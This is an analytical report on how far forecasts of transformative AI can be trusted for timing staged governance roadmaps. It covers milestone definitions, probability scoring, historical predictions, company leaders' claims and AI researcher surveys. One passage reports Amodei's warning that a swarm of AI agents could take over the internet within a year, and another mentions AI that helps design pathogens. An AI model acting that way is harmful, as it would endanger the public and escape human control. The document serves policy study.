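# How reliable are five-year and fifteen-year forecasts of transformative AI in staged governance plans?

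## What a staged AI governance plan assumes about timing

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive, and the laws, agencies and treaties that might govern it take years to build. Some planners respond with a staged roadmap, which sets light rules now and heavier ones later. The stages start either on set dates or when AI is measured to have reached set levels of capability, called capability triggers.

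Real proposals include both dated and conditional plans. *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, describes a path on which governments hold back superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) until 2040. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that halts dangerous advances until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk. Meeting that condition might take five years or fifty.

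A roadmap that starts now depends on forecasts over two periods. The five-year horizon runs from December 2026 to the end of 2031, and the roadmap's early stages have to work during that time. The fifteen-year horizon runs to the end of 2041.

### Where forecasts enter the plan

Take an invented plan that a government adopts in December 2026, in both designs.

| Stage | What happens | Start, by date | Start, by capability |
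|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A testing office opens, and AI companies report what their strongest systems can do | January 2027 | At once |
| 2 | Companies need a licence to train stronger systems | January 2030 | AI can replace a company's programmers |
| 3 | International inspectors check every large training run | January 2035 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The planners chose the dates because they expect the two milestones in those months. They also estimate that a licensing office or an inspectorate takes three years to set up.

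The dated version depends on when each milestone arrives. If AI can replace programmers by January 2028, companies train stronger systems for two years without a licence. If that happens only in 2034, the government runs a licensing regime for four years before the systems it was designed for exist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists harms from premature rules, including research that nobody pursues and a compliance burden that favours rich incumbents over start-ups.

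The capability version removes most of the dependence on arrival dates, though the testing office still has to open before there is anything for it to detect. What remains is the gap between milestones. Suppose the government begins to build the inspectorate on the day AI passes the trigger for stage 2. Then:

inspectorate's delay = time needed to build it − gap between the two milestones

If inspectors take three years to prepare after the trigger and are needed five years after it, they are ready two years early. If they are needed one year after it, they are two years late, however well the testing office does its job. The only remedy is to start preparing them before the trigger, and that decision again depends on a forecast.

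There is no settled estimate of the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale, which runs from minutes or days to decades or centuries. They also describe a camp that expects superintelligence to arrive a decade or more after AI fully automates research, because of shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect much faster progress. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's researchers would probably arrive during 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts would arrive before 2028. If the earlier of those dates proves right, stage 3 of the dated plan starts at least seven years too late.

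Forecasts of the gap also involve a good deal of manual adjustment. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes how Brendan Halstead adjusted its model's estimate of the time from automated programming to expert-level AI. The model leaves out AI's help with hardware research, so Halstead randomly applied a cap of two years, five years, ten years or none. Halstead also set a six-month minimum in a quarter of the simulated futures to allow for bottlenecks the model might have missed. These are reasonable guesses, but a government using the forecast to decide when to hire inspectors would be relying on them.

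A staged plan also has to forecast how long legislatures and civil services will need to act, and being too optimistic about this does the same damage as being too optimistic about AI. Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and portable benefits take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that waits for job losses before starting will leave the first workers to lose their jobs unprotected.

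Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters have made their dates conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Such forecasts are useful to a planner, who wants to know what would happen without the plan, but they are hard to check afterwards. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action and arrives in 2040 with it. An observer in 2031 who saw no superintelligence could not tell from that alone whether the policy had worked or the forecasters had been wrong.

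### What has to arrive

"Advanced AI" has no agreed meaning. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* reviews 101 definitions across 69 terms. The best-known term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work, but forecasters define it by different tests. A smaller set of milestones recurs in forecasts, including two from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023.

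| Milestone | What must be true | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI | Lifland, Halstead and colleagues |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead |
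| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues |
| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues |

The researchers' combined forecast for the last two rows gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, even though the two rows look like the same event, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. A final stage scheduled for 2045 would be about on time by the first date but seventy years early by the second.

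Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know what explains it. The wording or order of the questions may be responsible. The HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, but the full automation question did not. Respondents had also just considered several specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, before they answered about all jobs. Some may have thought "full automation" required employers to adopt the machines, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility. That misreading is easy to make, as Sarma and colleagues' summary also describes the 2116 figure as requiring economic deployment.

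The abbreviation HLMI can refer to two different thresholds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses it for *human-level* machine intelligence, reached when machines outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. A date for that milestone should be earlier than a date for "every task", so a chart that combines the two will show a trend that is partly due to the change of question.

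In a capability-based roadmap, the definition becomes part of the law, and it can go out of date. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of American export controls in the 1990s, which defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed processing speed. Because ordinary computers kept getting faster, the United States had to update the threshold six times within a decade.

Milestones also describe different stages of AI's arrival. Sarma and colleagues separate capability (a system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that built it), deployment (products and workplaces use it) and transformation (it measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states). An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Every milestone in the table above concerns capability,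 but transformative AI, by definition, concerns transformation. A forecast of TED-AI therefore can't be used to date transformative AI without an estimate of the lag between capability and transformation.

History suggests a long lag before AI has broad economic effects, while recent experience suggests a shorter one. American manufacturing as a whole gained productivity from electricity two to four decades after factories first adopted it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, although signing up for a chatbot requires much less change than rebuilding a factory around it. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable system might speed up its own adoption, in which case neither comparison would help much.

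The lag between AI capabilities and their effects on the labour market matters less for some rules than for others. An AI that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a hazard as soon as it exists, so a security stage needs a forecast of capability. Retraining programmes can start once the labour market is affected, if the government has prepared them in advance. A roadmap that ties both to a single "AGI date" will mistime at least one of them if the lag is long.

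### Dates, probabilities and scores

A single year is a poor summary of what a forecaster believes. The full belief is a probability distribution, which spreads 100% over all the possible arrival dates. Suppose someone holds this view of TED-AI:

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 20% | 25% |
| 2029 | 15% | 40% |
| 2030 | 10% | 50% |
| 2031 | 10% | 60% |
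| 2032–2041 (2.5% a year) | 25% | 85% |
| After 2041, or never | 15% | 100% |

The single most likely year (the mode) is 2028. The median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, is the end of 2030. Both summarize the same forecast, and the median is later because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. The cumulative probability is more useful to a planner than either date. It is 60% within the five-year horizon and 85% within the fifteen-year horizon.

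Newspapers have confused modal and median forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists articles in the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and elsewhere that compared the group's old modal year with its newer median dates. Part of the delay they reported came from this change of measure. The group accepts some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

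The chance of a late arrival deserves as much attention as the median date. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's model, with Halstead's settings, gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought that too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. The median stays before 2030 in both versions, but the chance of an arrival after January 2035 almost doubles, from a little over 10% to 20%.

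To test probabilities, one needs many forecasts and their outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score measures the error of each forecast and averages it:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and one is the worst possible. Imagine ten milestones, of which seven arrive on time. A forecaster who gave each of them 70% scores (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.21. One who gave each of them 95% scores 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time. Calibration alone is a modest achievement, though. A forecaster who gave 90% to the seven that arrived and 10% to the three that did not would score 0.01, because those forecasts also separate the events that happen from those that don't.

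We can learn very little about a forecaster from the score on a single event. If TED-AI fails to arrive by the end of 2031, the forecaster in the table, who gave it 60%, scores 0.36. We couldn't tell from that score whether the forecaster was badly wrong or mildly unlucky.

### What "reliable" can mean

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes a weather forecast's consistency (it matches what the forecaster believes), quality (it matches what happens) and value (it helps someone make a better decision). For a staged roadmap, "reliable" can therefore mean that the probabilities are honest, that the date is right, or that the forecast is good enough for a decision.

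Getting the date right is the most demanding standard for a forecast, and how close it must be depends on the plan. Sarma and colleagues call the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 one "of limited operational consequence". That may hold for the general argument for preparing, but the difference matters for an office that takes three years to open.

Honest probabilities involve both consistency and calibration. Outsiders can check calibration once enough forecasts have come due, but they can see little of a forecaster's consistency. This matters when the forecaster has a product to sell. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, notes that leaders of AI companies have the best view of the next systems but also an incentive to hype them.

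The third standard can be easier to meet. Suppose that introducing an emergency reporting rule causes a loss of 1 unit, and that not having it causes a loss of 5 units if TED-AI arrives before 2028. Introducing the rule is worthwhile if the probability of that arrival is above 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' range of 35–65% is wide, but all of it is above 20%, so it supports introducing the rule. If not having the rule caused a loss of only 2 units, the threshold would be 50%, and the same range would be too wide to decide the question. A forecast can therefore be precise enough for one stage of a roadmap but too vague for another.

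Few AGI forecasts can be put to any of these tests yet. A prediction that named a year now past has failed if AGI did not arrive, but it is too early to judge a median of 2033 or 2047. Vague wording also makes forecasts harder to test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to spell out what the company's "powerful AI" would do before giving the prediction a probability of around 6%.

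Forecasts of transformative AI have to be judged on indirect evidence, such as forecasts of intermediate milestones, which have erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. AI researchers, by contrast, underestimated progress. According to 80,000 Hours, in 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Accuracy on such forecasts may not carry over to AGI, which is further off and much harder to define.

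A forecaster who expects to name an earlier date next year should name it now, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the forecaster was slow to respond to evidence. A single large revision is harder to interpret. In August 2026 the most aggressive distribution in the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the AI-driven speed-up that the group estimated in November. A surprise of that size could mean that the model is wrong, but even a well-calibrated forecaster would see one about once in 25 forecasts.

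Comparing the promised and actual dates of other technologies can show how far engineers and planners tend to miss, and in which direction. However, none of those technologies could do part of the research on its own successor, and the shortest AI forecasts rely on AI doing so.

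## Dated predictions by researchers and company leaders since the 1950s

The oldest dated predictions about AI can be checked because their deadlines passed decades ago. In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, told an audience of operations researchers that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Simon and Allen Newell published both forecasts in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), along with two vaguer ones about music and psychology. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after Simon's prediction. The theorem took about as long, if the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra that a program by William McCune proved in 1996, counts as important.

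In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a person can do. There is still a great deal of physical work they can't do, so the twenty-year forecast is now more than forty years late. If a government had relied on it to schedule the last stage of a roadmap for 1985, that stage would still not have been reached.

Simon's misses are famous partly because they are so large. A fair test has to include predictions that nobody remembers.

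### The "always 20 years away" pattern

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a much larger collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) had searched the literature back to the 1950s and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. If a prediction gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if it gave a date with a 50% chance, he used that date. If someone had predicted only partial AI or only superintelligence, he used that date without adjusting it.

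The predicted dates varied widely, and experts commonly differed by fifty years. The predictions still clustered somewhat, with 21 of the 62 labelled expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert (39%) putting human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. A popular explanation is that twenty years is near enough to make a researcher's work look important but far enough away that the researcher will retire before the prediction can be proved wrong. The data gave little support to a rival theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

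Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that expert predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this conclusion rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced the mistake to a spreadsheet that had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each prediction was argued, where "expert authority" was one possible entry. As a result, experts who gave reasons were counted as non-experts, and five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

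Armstrong then counted the predictions again by occupation. The share that fell 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% among researchers working specifically on AGI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. Armstrong still sees a cluster in every group but the last. However, the data are sparse, and 27% of predictions falling within a fifteen-year range is weak evidence for a law about AI researchers.

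AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, also cleaned the data. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* leaves out duplicates, survey results entered as one person's view, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI. After a few additions, 65 predictions remained, and the median of Armstrong's dates was still 2030. AI Impacts also reinterpreted the statements, because Armstrong's midpoint rule could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart. Under its interpretation, the median date at which people implied AI was more likely than not was 2037.

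The choice of whose predictions to include affects the results more than how the predictions are coded. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, though these groups had only 13 and 16 members. Surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements did, as we would expect if people with surprising dates are more eager to announce them.

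Armstrong and Sotala also argued that newer predictions probably shared the faults of the 15 that had already failed, because those 15 had much the same spread of time horizons as the whole set. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that this doesn't follow, because short forecasts come due first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all three groups of forecasts from 1980 have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. Half the failures are ten-year forecasts, although only a third of all the forecasts were. If the failures in the real data resemble the whole set, later forecasters must have behaved differently from earlier ones.

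Early public predictions do look different. All six from before 1980 gave timelines shorter than the dataset's median of thirty years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But when Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers in the early 1970s, the median answer was fifty years. That figure is rough because the questionnaire seems to have had no option between twenty and fifty years, but Simon was probably more optimistic than most of the field.

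Predictions made before and after 2000 place AI a similar number of years ahead. A reasonable forecaster can keep predicting AI about twenty years away without ignoring evidence. Someone who gives AI a 3% chance of arriving in any year, and learns nothing new, will put the median arrival date about 23 years ahead every year until it arrives. A prediction made in 2012 that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years gives a date between 2027 and 2037, where many current forecasts also fall, so it may turn out to be right.

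### Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2028

Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people who question it in writing can't tell it from a human. He fits biological evolution, technology and computing to one accelerating trend, with Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) as a main input. Armstrong and Sotala objected that arguments from computing speed work only if AI needs no new ideas, and that many forecasters never show this. As an example of an idea whose arrival nobody could predict, they gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI in November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

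AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that scores well-known predictions, lists Kurzweil's prediction of a Turing test pass by 2029 as on track. Whether it comes true will depend on the test's rules, because fooling an ordinary person for five minutes is much easier than fooling experts who have hours to probe for weaknesses. Even passing the harder version wouldn't show that a machine can do most cognitive work, so planners would learn less about AGI from a pass than the fame of the date suggests.

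Shane Legg's forecast is more useful because it included probabilities. Legg (2009) published *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* in December 2009, shortly before co-founding the AI company DeepMind. It gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI, with a mean of 2028 and a 90% range of 2018 to 2036.

People often cite this forecast as a 50% chance by 2028. Legg did give that figure in a 2011 interview, but the original post implies a slightly earlier median. Legg later described the curve as log-normal, with a long tail of late dates. A log-normal curve that starts in 2010 and has that mode and mean reaches its median around now, at the end of 2026.

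Legg's reasoning for the date has held up fairly well. Legg expected supercomputers to reach a billion billion operations a second by about 2020, and the American machine Frontier did so on the standard test in 2022. Unlike many forecasters of the time, Legg saw computing power as the easier part and asked when researchers would find the right algorithms. Legg guessed that within ten years, deep learning and related methods would produce models that could play the role of the brain's cortex. Whether language models do that is debatable, but Legg was right to expect progress from deep learning.

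In the comments on the post, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% sure of an eighteen-year window when other capable people, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg replied that the few people who followed both neuroscience and AGI had similar estimates, but admitted they were probably a biased sample. Shulman's objection still stands. Among dozens of published dates, some were bound to be close, and we pick out Legg's now because it looks good.

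Legg's current forecast concerns "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reported even odds by 2028. In November 2026 Legg raised this to a provisional 65% before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Under his 2009 forecast, if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the chance that it arrives during 2027 is only about 13%. The difference must come from what Legg has seen since 2009 or from a less demanding definition of AGI.

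The accuracy of Legg's 2009 forecast depends on which definition of AGI is used to score it. Legg expects full AGI, which covers feats such as developing new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrives in 2027, full AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2033. The forecast would then be almost exactly right for minimal AGI and several years early for full AGI, though both dates would fall within its 90% range.

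### What company leaders said, and when it was due

Experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and Armstrong and Sotala thought AI forecasters had almost no such feedback. Leaders of AI companies now get some feedback, because many of their forecasts cover only a year or two.

Most of the wording below comes from the forum writer jessicata, who publishes a yearly review of AI predictions, and from the Indian news outlet NDTV. Altman's claim about agents comes from a January 2025 blog post. The last column gives each prediction's status on 5 December 2026.

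| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, 2025 | Superintelligence: "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not met, under four weeks left |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
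| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed |
| Anthropic, 2025 | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in 2–3 years | 2027–2028 | Open |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2029 | Open |
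| Altman, February 2026 | Superintelligence possible within two years | Early 2028 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), 2025 | AGI "probably like 3-5 years away" | 2028–2030 | Open |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | AGI by 2029 or 2030 | End of 2030 | Open |

Every prediction whose date has passed was too early, but some were worse than others. Musk defined superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything" and said it would arrive "for sure" by the end of 2026. If that means 99%, a miss would give a Brier score of 0.98, almost the worst possible. Altman wrote only that agents *may* join the workforce, so counting that as a plain failure is harsh. Hassabis's two forecasts, made about a year apart, give much the same years, so his date has not moved later.

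The verdict on Amodei's claim about code can depend on how code is measured, which he did not specify. Jessicata marks the claim false and rejects lines of code as a measure, since a simple script can generate any number of them. One commenter thought Amodei probably did mean lines of code, but then checked the transcript and found he was discussing jobs, which suggests he meant economically useful code. Another commenter cited an evaluation that found the claim false even for lines of code at Anthropic. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so the forecast looks too early but not absurd.

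Some open claims will be no easier to score. Anthropic defines "powerful AI" as matching Nobel Prize winners intellectually, but the tasks in its definition last hours, days or weeks, while prize-winning discoveries take years. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) reported Amodei's warning in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet "in 6-12 months". If September 2027 passes without an attack, Amodei can still say that one was possible.

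### Commercial bias and the size of the errors

Critics say that leaders give early dates because early dates make money. In Realtid's *AI-forskaren*, the Swedish researcher Pontus Wärnestål said that attributing enormous future value to a product raises its valuation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed confidentially to go public, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, so both have a reason to want higher valuations. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University gave Fortune (2025) a more innocent explanation, that people who expect the most from current methods are probably more likely to join the companies that use them. Both explanations imply that the dates are too early, but they don't show by how much.

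Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the eighteen months of progress up to October 2026. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but a listener who took their "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have been fairly accurate. Superforecasters, AI experts and the public all expected slower progress than occurred. This result suits Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, though Todd also marks several of those earlier forecasts as too slow.

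Forecasts differed most sharply in mathematics. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, a forecast that jessicata records as false. Todd reports that AI solved one of those problems in September 2026, two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem. If any AI counts, not only the o-series, McLau's forecast was about nine months too early. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected such a result around 2054. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, expected world-class AI mathematicians within a year. Todd counts Schmidt among the few who foresaw the progress, and notes that the AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

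Todd's verdict seems to clash with jessicata's. Of the eleven predictions about 2025 in jessicata's review, eight were too early and only one was too pessimistic about AI. Differences in the samples probably explain much of the clash. Jessicata collected predictions that people had volunteered, and warns that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect impressive AI. Todd relied heavily on panels and surveys, whose members answer questions set by others. AI Impacts had found a gap in the same direction in much older data. Planners who read only interviews will therefore tend to get earlier dates than those who read only surveys.

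Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Independence would remove the commercial motive, but independent forecasters made the larger error of the past eighteen months.

Todd's case is strongest for measured capabilities and revenue. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark-based forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that the industry was right about rapid improvement but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Todd agrees that large effects on employment and GDP have not appeared, but had not expected them by now.

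In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. But the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to figures that AI Forecast Ledger collected. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton explained that cheaper readings had led to more scans, and that he had assumed all radiologists worked like a former student of his who only read scans. Neither reason has much to do with how fast AI improved. A retraining programme timed by his forecast would have prepared for layoffs that did not happen.

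It is unclear how to apply Todd's correction to longer forecasts for the capability stages of a roadmap. If leaders' dates slip by up to a year whatever the forecast horizon, Altman's two-year forecast for superintelligence points to somewhere between early 2028 and early 2029. If events take up to three times as long as predicted, the range extends to early 2032, just past the five-year horizon. The same multiplier would move Hassabis's 2029 or 2030 to as late as 2038. Eighteen months of evidence is not enough to establish which version is right, and Simon's chess forecast would have needed a multiplier of four.

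## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys also reach researchers who would never give an interview, but the answers depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded.

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people, and they reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of the 170 who answered, 72 had attended two Oxford conferences on AGI, 43 had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, 29 were among the 100 most-cited AI authors, and 26 belonged to the Greek association for AI. About two-thirds of the respondents had therefore attended events that Müller or Bostrom helped to run.

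Müller and Bostrom's version of HLMI was easier to reach than the one in later surveys. It had to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", whereas the later version must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The median 50% date was 2040 among AGI conference-goers and 2048 or 2050 in the other three groups. The AGI group supplied 42% of the answers, which helps to explain why the overall median matched theirs. These figures exclude answers of "never", which 16.5% of respondents chose for the 90% date.

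Respondents also estimated how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions once high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) existed. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty, though the medians for the most-cited authors were 5% and 50%. By the overall medians, a government that waits for HLMI before starting three years of work on controls for superintelligence has at least a 10% chance of finishing too late.

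### Four waves of one survey

AI Impacts chooses researchers for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI by where they have published. In 2016 and 2022, Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 and 2024, they added four more conferences and journals.

| Survey | Answers | Response rate | HLMI, 50% date | Full automation of labour, 50% date |
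|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for the first three waves come from Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts published the December 2024 results only in September 2026, and the figures here come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts received 2,052 answers and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

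The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), AI Impacts' first report on the 2022 survey, described the forecast as about eight years shorter because HLMI had gone from 45 years away to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys. The report gave the date as 2059, one year earlier than the later paper did.

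The big change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, when the forecast dates moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for full automation. The addition of four venues does not explain this, since researchers from those venues gave similar answers to researchers from the original two. The dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Tasks already expected within a few years have less room to move, but since the date for "every task" moved so much more than the dates for individual tasks, part of the change was probably a shift in mood.

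Non-response could also bias the results. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who are not worried about AI may never have opened the survey. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about traits they could look up, but not about opinions on AI, which are unknown for people who did not answer.

AI Impacts acknowledges that its survey probably under-represents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it draws on. This probably makes the survey's forecast dates later. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that, among 25 researchers interviewed in 2025, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. Nationality also seems to matter,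 since in the first three waves of the AI Impacts survey, people with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than people with one from North America.

### How three answers become one date

The dates in the table are not the median of the dates that respondents gave. Grace and colleagues calculate them in four steps:

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. One might give HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50.
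2. The researchers fit a gamma curve to the three pairs. This is a smooth curve that starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. It has two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale, and a computer picks the values that bring it closest to the three stated probabilities.
3. For every future year, they average the probabilities on all the curves.
4. The year in which that average reaches 50% is the published date.

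In symbols, if Fᵢ(t) is the height of respondent i's curve at year t and there are n respondents:

average probability by year t = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n

For the respondent in step 1, a curve with shape 1.5 and scale 16.9 years gives 10%, 50% and 88% at the three dates. These are close to the respondent's answers, but a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot match every set of three points.

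Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that some of the gamma curves fitted them very poorly. One respondent thought the event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Replacing the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points barely changed the combined result. Taking the median of the probabilities for each year instead of the mean changed it a great deal, as did merging the questions about tasks and occupations with equal weight.

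| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, original method | 2051 | 2110 (published as 2116) | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Merging moves the date for a 50% chance from 2047 to 2073 without any new data. That 26-year shift is larger than the change in the HLMI date between the 2016 and 2024 surveys. On the original HLMI curve, the chance of arrival by the end of the five-year horizon is about 20%. The merged curve does not reach 20% until 2048, seven years after the fifteen-year horizon ends.

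Adamczewski wanted a single figure because people quote the survey selectively. Of 20 works that cited it, seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six of these gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Merging the questions prevents this selective quoting, but it also combines two contradictory answers, and the truth may not lie between them.

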